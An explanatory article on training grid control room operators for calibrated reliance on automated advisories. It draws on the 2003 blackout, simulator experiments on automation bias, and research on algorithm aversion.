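# Training control room operators for calibrated reliance on automated advisories

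## What it means to rely on an advisory too much or too little

Calibrated reliance means relying on a tool as much as its reliability in the present situation warrants. The idea comes from research on how people work with automation, and it applies wherever software advises a person who makes the final decision, as in the control room of an electricity grid. Operators there already work with software that forecasts, diagnoses and recommends, and utilities are adding machine learning tools, which derive their rules from past data instead of an engineer's instructions. An operator who follows wrong advice can overload a line, while one who ignores correct advice can miss the chance to relieve an overload while that is still easy. Training can make both mistakes rarer.

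### The control room and its advisories

Operators run the high-voltage transmission grid in real time. They open and close breakers, ask power plants for more or less output and, in an emergency, cut off some customers to save the rest of the system. A reliability coordinator above them oversees the systems of several neighbouring utilities.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the final report on the 2003 North American blackout, describes the tools operators use. SCADA, the data-acquisition system, collects breaker positions, voltages and power flows from substations at intervals from a few seconds to several minutes. A state estimator fits those measurements to a mathematical model of the network to estimate voltages and flows, including at points without instruments. Contingency analysis uses that estimate to simulate losing one line or generator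 at a time and find which losses would overload other equipment. Engineers call a system that can survive any single loss "N-1 secure".

Control rooms use alarms because nobody can watch every value at once. A status alarm signals that a breaker has opened or closed, and a limit alarm signals that a voltage or flow has crossed a set value. Control rooms also receive forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output. All of these are advisories, meaning that software produces them and an operator decides what to do with them.

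Advisories differ in how much of the operator's thinking they replace. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens orders automation by stage, from filtering information through diagnosis to choosing and carrying out an action. He argues that tools at later stages help more when they work, but that people cope worse when those tools fail. A recommendation to shift generation from one plant to another takes over the diagnosis that an alarm would leave to the operator.

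### The errors and their names

An operator with calibrated reliance might set reserves by the wind forecast on ordinary days but hold extra capacity when an ice storm approaches, if the forecast has been inaccurate during icing before. Operators can err by relying on an advisory too much or too little, and researchers have several names for these errors.

Complacency is checking an automated function less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. For example, an operator is complacent if they never compare the state estimator's flows with the raw meter readings during a week when technicians are replacing the estimator's data links. Judging complacency requires a standard for how much checking would have been right. Otherwise, anyone whose tool failed could be called complacent. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey set such a standard by listing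 the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, then counted how many of them participants looked at.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. For example, software might name a failed transformer as the cause of a disturbance, and the operator might stop looking even though two other readings point to a faulty sensor. Wickens distinguishes automation bias, in which people follow the automation's advice without looking at the data behind it, from complacency, in which they stop watching the process.

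Relying too much on an advisory tool can lead to an omission error, which is failing to notice a problem because the tool gave no alert. For example, a line trips, no alarm sounds, and the operator carries on. A commission error is acting on an advisory that is wrong. For example, if the software's model still contains a line that is out of service, it may recommend a change in generation that overloads another line when the operator makes it.

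Disuse is the opposite failing, ignoring or switching off a tool that would have improved performance. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility at the centre of the 2003 blackout, did not run a contingency analysis after it lost a 597-megawatt generating unit at 13:31 that day, and did not routinely run such studies. The task force's simulations showed that from 15:05 the system could no longer survive the loss of certain single components. The term "disuse" describes only the behaviour, which can result from habit as easily as from distrust.

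### Silence and alerts

An alarm system informs the operator in two ways, by sounding and by staying quiet. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, separated the responses. Compliance is acting when an alert appears. Reliance, in Meyer's narrow sense, is refraining from action as long as no alert appears. (Calibrated reliance is broader and covers both.)

The two deserve separate treatment because the evidence behind them differs. Let p be the share of the time in which the grid is in danger, h the share of dangers that the tool catches, and f the share of safe moments in which it raises a false alert. Then:

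- probability of danger, given an alert = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)
- probability of safety, given silence = (1 − p)(1 − f) / ((1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − h))

Operators' compliance with alerts should depend on how often the alerts are right, and their reliance on the tool's silence should depend on how often silence means there is no danger. Suppose a tool checks the grid 10,000 times, and there is real danger in 100 of those checks. It catches 95 of the 100 and raises false alerts in 495 (5 per cent) of the 9,900 safe checks. Only 95 of its 590 alerts are real, about one in six. Its silence is much stronger evidence, because only 5 of the 9,410 checks without an alert involve real danger, or roughly one in 1,900. A sensible operator would investigate every alert before doing anything drastic, but would not recheck every display while the tool is silent.

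Two tools with the same overall reliability can require different habits from operators. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues gave two groups of drone pilots aids that were both 60 per cent reliable, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses. False alerts give pilots reason to doubt the aid when it signals a problem, while misses give them reason to doubt it when it is silent. People may not keep these two kinds of doubt separate, however. In some experiments, false alerts lowered both compliance (responding to alerts) and reliance (assuming all is well when there is no alert), while misses lowered only reliance.

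When Bahner and colleagues exposed engineering students to missed alarms, the students watched more closely when the aid gave no alarm but checked its diagnoses no more than other trainees did. A course that improves one of these habits may therefore not improve the other.

### Misuse, disuse and trust

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley set out the vocabulary that much of this research still uses. They defined use as an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off, misuse as overreliance, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions, and disuse as neglect of the automation. They wrote that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that these often arise because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. In the invented tool above, for example, five alerts in six are false even though the false-alert rate is only 5 per cent,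 and an operator who has checked enough false alerts will stop responding to them. Their fourth term, abuse, applies to designers and managers who automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people left supervising it, a fault that training the operator does not remove.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) examines the attitude behind the behaviour that Parasuraman and Riley classified. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do; overtrust leads to misuse and distrust to disuse. Lee and See argue that trust calibrated on average also needs resolution, so that a large change in the tool's capability produces a comparably large change in trust, and specificity, so that it attaches to a particular function at a particular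 time. An operator might trust a load forecast on weekdays and doubt it on public holidays, or trust a tool's alarms and doubt its diagnoses. People base such trust on how the automation has performed, how it works, and what its designers intended it to do. A trainer can teach all three, though Lee and See warn that making information available does not by itself produce appropriate trust.

Wickens notes that trust and reliance are often only weakly correlated. People do tasks they enjoy by hand even when they trust the automation, and they use automation they distrust when the workload or a supervisor leaves them no choice. A course may therefore change operators' scores on a trust questionnaire without changing how they behave at the console.

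Nor can a utility simply hire people who are not complacent by nature. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) reviews an experiment in which undergraduates who scored high on a complacency questionnaire monitored an automated system worse than low scorers. Lee and See cite a study with the reverse result, in which high scorers caught 53.4 per cent of automation failures and low scorers 18.7 per cent. Occupational experience may matter more. Lee and See also report that pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did. If certified grid operators resemble the pilots, experiments on students may understate how strongly operators rely on familiar tools, but nobody can estimate the difference from a comparison in another trade.

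### The silent alarm of August 14, 2003

The 2003 blackout left up to 50 million people without power in eight US states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004). It cost $6 billion or more by some estimates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The task force reconstructed the afternoon's events nearly minute by minute.

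Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while processing an event, and no further alarms reached the consoles or the log. Engineers can set up an alarm system to warn of its own failure, but FirstEnergy's had no such feature. At 14:41 the server that hosted the alarms failed, and its programs, including the stalled alarm process, moved to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Support staff received automatic pages and restarted the main server. At 15:08 they saw that every expected process was running and believed they had solved the problem. The alarms were still frozen, but the staff did not ask the operators whether they worked.

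Between 15:05 and 15:42, three 345-kilovolt lines touched overgrown trees and tripped, and each trip shifted load onto the remaining lines. FirstEnergy's system was still collecting largely valid data. An operator could have found the trips, though slowly, by paging through the displays by hand, but nobody in the room knew there was a reason to look.

FirstEnergy's operators received evidence of trouble by telephone. At 14:32 the neighbouring utility, American Electric Power (AEP), called about a brief trip on a line the two companies shared. FirstEnergy's operators had seen nothing at their end. They discussed the call with some concern at 14:51 but did not pursue it. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its own equipment, and a FirstEnergy operator replied that, without any trouble or alarms, they saw no problem. Around 15:35 power plants began to report voltage spikes. One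 operator guessed that the fault was "somebody else's problem", adding, "I'm not showing anything." At 15:42, about 88 minutes after the last valid alarm, an operator told support staff that nothing seemed to be updating. The cascade began at about 16:06.

This was an omission error, and in Meyer's terms a failure of reliance, because the operators trusted the absence of alerts rather than complying with a false one. They also showed automation bias during the phone calls, when they trusted an empty screen over a neighbour's confirmed report. On most days, silence would have been good evidence that nothing was wrong, but that holds only while the tool is running, since a stalled tool stays silent even in danger. The operators needed to ask whether the alarms still worked, and there were clues that they did not. Remote consoles had failed, screens that normally refreshed in one to three seconds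 took up to 59, and the pens on the strip charts drew flat lines. The task force found no sign that anyone had noticed the charts.

It is harder to say whether the operators were complacent. The alarm software had failed before, which was a reason to check more, but no one can scan hundreds of values by hand all day. It would be fairer to expect them to verify the alarms after AEP's first call.

FirstEnergy's operators had learned on the job, without simulator training or formal preparation for recognising emergencies, although all held certification from NERC, the North American grid reliability body. Better training is a plausible but unproven remedy. The control room also had no wall map of the system, its operators kept separate handwritten logs, and support staff did not tell them about the failed servers. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed"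 as an explanation and traces the causes to the decisions of people and organisations.

The lack of a warning also misled FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, the Midwest ISO, but for a different reason. Its monitoring tool was running, but the tool's model still showed the first tripped line in service, so it predicted no overload if the next line failed. An alert that the software had stopped, which FirstEnergy lacked, would not have caught this. The operator has to know what the tool's answer depends on. The same is true for a machine-learning tool that keeps producing forecasts outside its operating envelope, the range of conditions in which it has been shown to perform acceptably.

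Anyone who trains grid operators therefore has to ask whether it helps trainees to experience a tool failing, and whether too much of this can make them stop using a good tool. How can an instructor teach where a machine-learning tool works and what it will do next? Airlines and nuclear plants have trained people to supervise automation for decades, but which of their methods would work for the grid? Does making operators answerable for their decisions improve their checking, and would a better display help more than any course? Utilities also need to know what others already teach, whether the North American training standard PER-005-2 requires them to cover tool failures, and how to keep a course current when the software changes. Most of the relevant experiments tested students on simulators, so each answer also depends on how well the results apply to certified operators.

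## Letting trainees experience the tool failing

In failure-exposure training, the instructor warns trainees that a decision-support tool will sometimes be wrong and also makes it fail while they are using it on a simulator, so that they see the consequences before they face them at work. Experiments in simulated process control suggest that experiencing failures changes trainees' behaviour more than a warning does, but mainly for the kind of failure they experienced. Most of this evidence comes from one laboratory, at the Berlin Institute of Technology, which tested engineering students on one simulator.

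### The simulator and its aid

The simulator, AutoCAMS, imitates the life-support system of a spacecraft. Five subsystems hold oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and other conditions in the cabin within target ranges. They run automatically until a valve leaks or jams, or a sensor fails. This system has little in common with a power grid, but in both cases a person monitors a mostly automatic process and steps in when something breaks.

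A software aid called AFIRA helps with the faults. Bahner and colleagues describe a version in which a fault runs as follows:

1. A master alarm comes on, and AFIRA displays a diagnosis and a list of actions.
2. The participant clicks an icon to confirm having noticed the alarm.
3. The participant can check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and a graph of the past four minutes. Each reading stays hidden until the participant clicks on it, and it disappears again after ten seconds.
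4. The participant sends a repair order and controls the faulty subsystem by hand in the meantime. The repair takes 60 seconds and works only if the diagnosis was right.
5. The participant makes sure that all values are back in range and switches off the alarm mode.

Participants also have to write down one reading every minute and click on a symbol that appears at random. Checking a tank level therefore takes time away from other tasks.

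AFIRA can miss a fault, in which case no alarm appears and the participant has to find the fault unaided. This can lead to an omission error. AFIRA can also raise the alarm but name the wrong fault, which can lead to a commission error.

Hiding the readings lets the researchers compare what each participant opened with their list of the readings relevant to each diagnosis:

verification score = relevant readings opened before sending the repair order / all relevant readings

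A participant who opens three of four relevant readings scores 0.75. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, refined the score by separating readings that only help from those a participant must see to be certain. Two readings are enough to diagnose the simplest faults. The hardest require two readings and two trial interventions in the system, because two different faults look alike until the operator intervenes and watches the response.

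When AFIRA is silent, there is no diagnosis to verify, so no such list exists. Bahner and colleagues instead counted how many readings per minute participants opened in the two minutes before each fault. A grid control room permanently displays many of its values, so an instructor there could not just count clicks and would have to ask trainees what they had looked at.

### A warning compared with an experience

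Bahner and colleagues recruited 24 students for their experiment on missed alarms and excluded one who did not follow the prescribed procedure. The students learned to find and manage faults by hand in a four-hour session, and learned to use AFIRA on another day. The experimenters told them all that AFIRA could fail and that they should cross-check it.

AFIRA then handled all ten training faults correctly for half the students (the warned group) and missed two of the ten for the other half (the exposed group). To make sure that nobody in the exposed group overlooked the misses, the experimenters had the students record every fault they found and told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done. The exposed group therefore experienced the failures together with a debriefing, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

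The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. AFIRA handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. The head counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Measure | Warned group | Exposed group |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while AFIRA was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% (8 of 10) | 18.2% (2 of 11) |
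| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22.2% (2 of 9) | 18.2% (2 of 11) |
| Relevant readings opened before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The gap at the first miss is large enough to take seriously, even with only ten people in each group. One person moves a group's percentage by ten points, but chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a hundred experiments.

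The gap had disappeared by the second miss because the warned group had improved. One real failure during the test taught them roughly what two staged failures had taught the exposed group, but that fault continued until the cabin reached a critical state. A utility that relies on warnings alone likewise leaves its operators to learn from a real failure on the grid. The FirstEnergy operators of August 2003 were in the same position as the warned group at its first miss, except that their alarm system kept missing every event for the rest of the afternoon.

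It is less clear why exposure worked. The exposed group opened about a third more readings while AFIRA was silent, but this extra checking may not explain the benefit. Bahner and colleagues found no significant difference in checking between the students who caught the first miss and those who overlooked it. The exposed students may have read the same displays with more suspicion, or the sample may have been too small to show a link between checking and catching the miss.

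Exposure to misses had no measurable effect on how students handled diagnoses. With only 23 people, a modest benefit could have gone undetected, though hardly one as large as the effect on missed faults. How much each student checked did matter for diagnoses. Over the nine faults that AFIRA had diagnosed correctly, the students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89 per cent of the relevant readings, compared with 49 per cent for those who later accepted it.

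### Training on one failure and meeting another

The Berlin laboratory had already tried the reverse arrangement, in which AFIRA gave false diagnoses during training but missed nothing. According to Bahner and colleagues' summary of that work, students who had met false diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly than students who had only been warned, but they did not check more while the aid was silent. The second finding came from an unplanned, exploratory analysis, and the experiment on missed alarms was partly meant to test the idea properly.

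Manzey and colleagues report that 21 per cent of participants in the 2008 version of the experiment followed a wrong diagnosis. That is about five of the 24 participants. This is too few to show whether exposure prevented mistakes as well as increasing checking.

Another team trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control plant with an automatic fault-repair system. The system was fully reliable for some participants, sometimes missed faults for others, and sometimes gave wrong diagnoses for the rest. A week later, the participants worked for three hours and encountered both kinds of failure. Automation bias was very high when people who had trained on misses encountered a wrong diagnosis. Across the experiment, wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than misses did.

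One reading of this is that exposure to misses teaches trainees that the tool can overlook a fault, but not that it can misdiagnose one. If the tool correctly identifies every fault it reports during training, trainees have good reason, from the session alone, to conclude that its diagnoses are dependable. But the instructor has chosen which failures to show, and trainees mistake that selection for the tool's real record.

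When simulator time is short, there is a case for prioritizing practice with wrong diagnoses over practice with missing ones, because an operator who receives no diagnosis at least knows that they need to make one. In another process-control experiment, participants used an aid that worked perfectly for several trials and then either became unavailable or gave wrong advice. Accuracy fell in both groups, but much more in the group that received wrong advice.

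The evidence is mixed on whether people who distrust one function of a system also come to distrust its others. Bahner and colleagues note that their result conflicts with an earlier experiment in which distrust spread between separate functions, and some of the work on false alerts described in the previous section also suggests that it spreads. AFIRA's two functions are easy to tell apart because an empty screen looks nothing like a written diagnosis. Operators may find it harder to keep their doubts separate when a grid tool shows an alarm, a cause and a recommended switching action in one window.

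### The first failure and the second

Warning people that an aid can fail still leaves much room for error when it first gives bad advice. In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 42 students one of three versions of AFIRA and had another 14 work without it. The simplest version only diagnosed faults, another also listed the necessary actions, and the most automated one carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. The researchers told all three groups that the aid was not perfect and that they must check it. The aid then gave at least 18 correct diagnoses in a row before naming a wrong fault.

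Eighteen of the 42 students using the aid (43 per cent) followed its wrong diagnosis, whereas 13 of the 14 working unaided diagnosed the same fault correctly. On the other faults, the aid raised accuracy to almost 100 per cent, compared with about 91 per cent for the unaided group, so removing the aid would have been a poor remedy. The researchers had expected more commission errors with more automation, but the rates for the three versions of the aid (43, 50 and 36 per cent) did not differ significantly.

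Their next experiment asked whether one earlier failure protects people against another. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, had described what appears to be the same experiment in 2010, with the same sample and identical results, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. The 88 students all used the most automated version of AFIRA. Half of them met a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session. AFIRA then gave either five correct diagnoses over half an hour or 20 over two hours, after which everyone met a wrong diagnosis. These are the numbers who followed it:

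| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

The rows add up to 9 of 44 (20 per cent) against 2 of 44 (4.5 per cent), and Manzey and colleagues conclude that experiencing failures may be an effective countermeasure to automation bias. The figures narrowly support this conclusion. If one more student with an earlier failure had followed the advice, the difference would not have been significant at the usual threshold on the same test.

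The table also leaves it unclear how long the protection lasts. Nearly all of the difference comes from the students tested after half an hour, where the count is six to nil. Among those tested after two hours, it is three to two. Manzey and colleagues argue that the effect on behaviour endures, because over the two hours the students with an early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings and the others 92.0 per cent, and this gap showed no sign of closing even as trust in the aid recovered. That is good evidence that a checking habit can survive two hours of faultless service. But errors were about equally common in those two groups, so it does not show that the habit was still preventing errors at the end of the two hours. The numbers are too small to show whether the protection lasts.

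This experiment also differs from a training course in the timing of the failure. The early failure came at the start of the working session, after a practice trial in which AFIRA had been right throughout. The experiment therefore shows how a recent failure affects someone at the console, but not whether a failure experienced in a classroom months earlier has the same effect. The closest evidence on that question is the one-week experiment, which found that training on misses left people very vulnerable to wrong diagnoses.

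### Three routes to a commission error

People who follow wrong advice do not all make the same mistake. Manzey and colleagues distinguish three.

- **Incomplete checking.** The operator acts before looking at everything needed to verify the advice.
- **Discounting contrary data.** The operator sees the conflicting reading, understands that it conflicts, and sides with the tool anyway.
- **Looking without seeing.** The operator opens the right display and looks at the reading, but does not take in what it means.

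In the experiment with 42 aided students, some looked at the readings without taking them in. Of the 18 who followed AFIRA's wrong diagnosis, seven had skipped a necessary reading. The other 11 had opened every necessary reading and still followed the diagnosis, although the readings clearly contradicted it. The students who weren't fooled spent longer on each reading when the diagnosis was wrong than when it was right, which suggests that they had noticed something odd. Those who were fooled spent no longer than usual.

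To find out what such people had taken in, the researchers stopped the simulation in the later experiment as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who accepted it, six had not finished checking. Four had opened everything but could not report it correctly, and three of those four said the nitrogen flow had been normal when it had been much too low. Only one knew that the data contradicted the aid, and he could not give a clear reason for following it. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

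The four students may instead have seen the true nitrogen flow, accepted the wrong diagnosis, and later misremembered the flow as normal because the diagnosis implied it. A questionnaire given after the decision cannot rule this out. The earlier group's unchanged pace fits inattention better, but that group was made up of different people, and all the evidence for looking without seeing comes from about 15 students.

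The difference between failing to take in data and discounting it still matters for training. An instructor who watches only whether trainees open the right displays will pass those who look without taking in the data. Asking trainees to state the value and say whether it fits the diagnosis would catch them. More checking does not help operators who understand the data but discount it. They need practice in deciding between a tool and an instrument that disagree. Discounting was rare in the experiment where researchers asked about it, but the participants were students on a simulated spacecraft. Operators may feel more pressure to trust a tool because their supervisor bought it.

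How thoroughly people check a diagnosis depends partly on how much work the check takes. In the experiment with three versions of AFIRA, students completed about 98 per cent of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91 per cent for the hardest. On the hardest faults, users of the most automated version skipped the most steps, usually by looking at the readings but leaving out the trial interventions. An exercise built around an easily disproved diagnosis would therefore miss the situations where people are most likely to skip a step.

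### A failure for each function

Based on their results, Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover every automated function and the ways each can fail. For a grid tool that raises alarms, identifies causes and recommends actions, that means at least three exercises. In one, a line trips on the simulator and no alarm appears, although the measured flows have changed. In another, the tool attributes the fault to a piece of equipment when the readings point to a faulty sensor. In the last, it identifies the cause correctly but recommends a change in generation that would overload another line. Each exercise needs evidence of the failure that the trainee could find in time, as AutoCAMS always provided. Without it, the trainee learns that nothing can be done when the tool fails.

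The rule is a sensible inference, but none of these experiments tested it. They trained people on misses or on wrong diagnoses, and no group trained on both. Nobody knows whether combining the two would help more than either alone, or whether trainees who see every function fail would stop using the aid. The experiments also covered only two functions, and AFIRA never raised a false alarm or made a forecast in them. It would be hard to train people on wrong wind forecasts in the same way, because an operator cannot verify a forecast by opening four readings, and the evidence that it was wrong may arrive only hours later.

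It is uncertain how far the results carry over to certified operators, who might do better or worse than the students. Manzey and colleagues consider engineering students fairly similar to the people who use such systems, and their students had practised on the simulator for hours and passed a test before the experiment began. A certified operator knows the grid far better than a student knows a space cabin after two days, and might spot an implausible diagnosis at once. But the operator may also have seen a tool be right for five years, and may check it less as a result. Laboratory experiments compress that history into an afternoon, as Manzey and colleagues acknowledge, and 20 correct diagnoses are a poor substitute for several thousand.

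Real failures have not always had the effect that staged ones had in Berlin. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed before August 2003, and its operators still trusted an empty screen. One difference may be the debriefing. The exposed students learned after every unit which faults they had overlooked, whereas support staff in a control room can repair a software failure that the operators hardly hear about. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. The experiments here suggest the milder conclusion that training does not prevent it in everyone, since two of the 44 students who had already seen AFIRA fail still followed it the next time.

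The studies date from 2006 to 2016, before utilities had today's machine-learning tools, and the longest interval between training and test was a week. A utility with a training simulator could fill much of this gap. It could warn one group of its own operators that the tool can fail, and have a second group experience a missed alarm and a wrong diagnosis, followed by a debriefing. Six months later, it could include one unannounced failure of each kind in an ordinary refresher session for both groups. With only 20 operators in each group, the test would be about as large as the Berlin ones, but it would use actual control room operators and a far more realistic delay.

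## When failure training produces distrust of a reliable tool

Failure-exposure training is meant to make operators check a tool more, but it can also make them distrust a reliable one. In the Berlin experiment on missed alarms, AFIRA failed on two of the ten training faults, far more often than a utility would tolerate in service. A trainee who treats the class as a sample of normal service will expect too many errors. People also give a lot of weight to errors they have seen. The operator may then check advisories that are not worth the time, or stop using the tool altogether.

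Instructors cannot avoid creating this distrust by staging failures at their real rate. If a tool is wrong once in 1,000 advisories, a session with 20 advisories has only about a 2 per cent chance of containing an error. To make a session useful, instructors have to stage failures more often than they really occur, then correct the resulting impression in the rest of the course.

### When a check is worth the time

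An operator should check an advisory when the loss that the check can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

(1 − p) × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the advisory is right in the present situation, d is the chance that a check catches an error, L is the staff time lost by acting on a wrong advisory, and c is the staff time a check takes. Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and catches 80 per cent of errors, and a wrong advisory normally takes 500 minutes of staff time to correct.

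| Error rate (1 − p) | Loss if wrong | Expected saving from a check | Worth 2 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 minutes | 0.01 × 0.8 × 500 = 4 minutes | Yes |
| 0.1% | 500 minutes | 0.001 × 0.8 × 500 = 0.4 minutes | No |
| 0.1% | 50,000 minutes | 0.001 × 0.8 × 50,000 = 40 minutes | Yes |

With a loss of 500 minutes, checking breaks even at an error rate of 0.5 per cent. Nobody can say exactly how many minutes of staff time a blackout is worth, but an operator only needs to judge whether the loss exceeds the break-even point. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, that point is 2,500 minutes, or about 42 hours of work. An operator could reasonably accept a tool's routine suggestions unchecked but verify every recommendation that might start a cascade.

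Suppose a trainee leaves the class believing that the tool is wrong one time in five. By that estimate, a check saves 80 minutes on average, so the trainee checks everything. If the tool's real error rate is 0.1 per cent and it produces 100 routine advisories in a 12-hour shift, the operator takes 200 minutes away from watching the grid to make checks that prevent an expected loss of 40 minutes.

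The rule also leaves out the harm a check can do when it leads a distrustful operator to reject a correct advisory. Suppose this happens with 1 per cent of correct advisories, and each rejection also loses 500 minutes. At a 1 per cent error rate, these rejections lose about 5 minutes per advisory, more than the 4 minutes that the check saves. Teaching operators to check without teaching them to judge what they find can therefore lose more time than it saves.

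### Abandoning an aid after seeing it err

Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three experiments in which university students decided, with the help of an automated aid, whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters had explained why the aid might err.

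Researchers call the preference for a human forecaster over a better statistical one "algorithm aversion". Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) reports five studies that tested whether seeing an algorithm err causes this preference. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers who had to predict how business students would rank in their class. A statistical model predicted the ranks from the same data. Some participants first saw the results of 15 of the model's forecasts, some saw the results of 15 of their own, some saw both, and some saw neither. Each participant then chose whether their bonus for the next ten forecasts would depend on their own predictions or the model's.

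A later study recruited 1,036 people online and used the same design with a different task, ranking US states by number of departing airline passengers. Two reanalyses of the original data, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, report how many participants chose the model.

| Forecasts seen before choosing | Business students | Airline passengers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
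| Their own | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

The model forecast better than people did in both tasks. In the airline task, people's forecasts were off by 8.3 ranks on average and the model's by 4.3. Across the five studies, 83 per cent of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. Participants consistently lost confidence in the model after seeing its errors, but did not consistently lose confidence in themselves after seeing their own larger errors.

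These results do not transfer directly to a control room. The admissions model was more accurate than the participants, but it still came within five percentiles of the right answer less than one time in five. People who saw it miss repeatedly had some reason to doubt it, even if they had more reason to doubt themselves. They also had to accept or reject the model for a whole set of forecasts, whereas an operator can judge each advisory separately. The closest parallel on the grid is a wind or demand forecast, which is nearly always off by some amount. A diagnosis is usually either right or wrong, and a good diagnostic tool can go a long time without a visible error.

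People also do not seem to dislike algorithms from the start. Most of those who had not seen the model's forecasts chose it. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, likewise found no systematic preference for human answers when participants evaluated answers to economic questions. Trainers have to worry about the experience of errors, which failure-exposure training deliberately provides.

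### False alarms and small errors

Even harmless errors can lower trust. In two experiments on a simulated process-control task, Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust significantly, even when it had no effect on the system's performance. A false alarm is often this kind of error, because the operator checks, finds nothing and loses only a few minutes. Exercises with false alarms may also be more likely to lead to disuse than exercises with missed alarms, since false alarms can make people doubt a tool when it is silent as well as when it gives an alert.

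In Muir and Moray's experiments, distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to separate components or other systems. If operators regard a grid tool's alarms and recommendations as one product, false alarms in class may lead them to doubt its recommendations too. The instructor can at least say which function failed and show the others working.

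Ignoring an imperfect tool can waste more time than checking its alerts. Only 95 of the 590 alerts from the hypothetical tool in the first section were real. At two minutes each, investigating all of them would take 1,180 minutes, or about 20 hours. If the checks confirm 80 per cent of the real dangers, and each of those would otherwise lead to 500 minutes of lost time, the operator avoids losing 38,000 minutes, or about 633 hours. An operator who has learned to ignore the alerts saves the 20 hours of checking but loses those 633 hours.

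An experiment in *Operators’ adaptation to imperfect automation* supports the same conclusion for alarms that sometimes missed events. Groups with alarms between 69 and 94 per cent reliable all did better at a monitoring task than a group with no alarms, though people using the least reliable alarms had to pay more attention and did worse on a second task. Because these alarms erred by missing events, the experiment does not show how much alarms that are often false would help.

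### How long the distrust lasts

The evidence that a failure-heavy course does lasting harm is weak. In one experiment, 40 people trained for three hours on a process-control simulation, with automation that was either fully reliable or right only half the time. They then worked for two and a half hours with automation that was either 100 or 60 per cent reliable. They could choose among six levels of automation, so anyone who distrusted it could do more by hand. Most did not switch levels often, and most chose a level that automated most tasks but left the decisions to them. The automation's reliability during training had no strong effect on their later performance or complacency.

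This result also raises doubts about failure-exposure training. If three hours with automation that fails half the time produces little lasting distrust, it may also produce little lasting vigilance, and participants who worked with fully reliable automation in the test did become complacent. But the experiment was small. If participants were split evenly, each combination of training and test had ten people, too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

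Trust can recover once people see the tool work again. In the experiment with an early wrong diagnosis, Reichenbach and colleagues found that about 20 correct diagnoses made up for the trust lost to one failure. In the one-week experiment, the differences in trust that training had produced disappeared during the test. Failure does not always reduce trust. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, trust unexpectedly rose after people had worked with a failing robot.

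None of this shows how many weeks an operator would need to regain trust. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, points out that the usual theory describes trust as adjusting continuously but does not explain how it develops around a temporary failure. If the number of successes matters more than the time that passes, recovery will depend heavily on how often the tool gives advice. A tool that gives 100 advisories a shift could supply 20 correct ones within a few hours, while one that recommends how to restore power after an outage, and is used twice a year, would need ten years. Distrust of rarely used tools is therefore the greater worry, especially since their advice is often the most important.

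### Correcting the impression left by the class

The simplest remedy is to tell trainees the tool's real failure rate. An instructor might say that the tool will fail in three of today's ten exercises, but that it failed in only four of its last 5,000 recommendations on the utility's grid. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites experiments in which people relied more on advice that researchers had described as more accurate, so such a statement can change behaviour. It may also make the first error less of a shock. People in the airline study who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human’s trustworthiness* notes that trust falls more steeply after a failure when people had high expectations.

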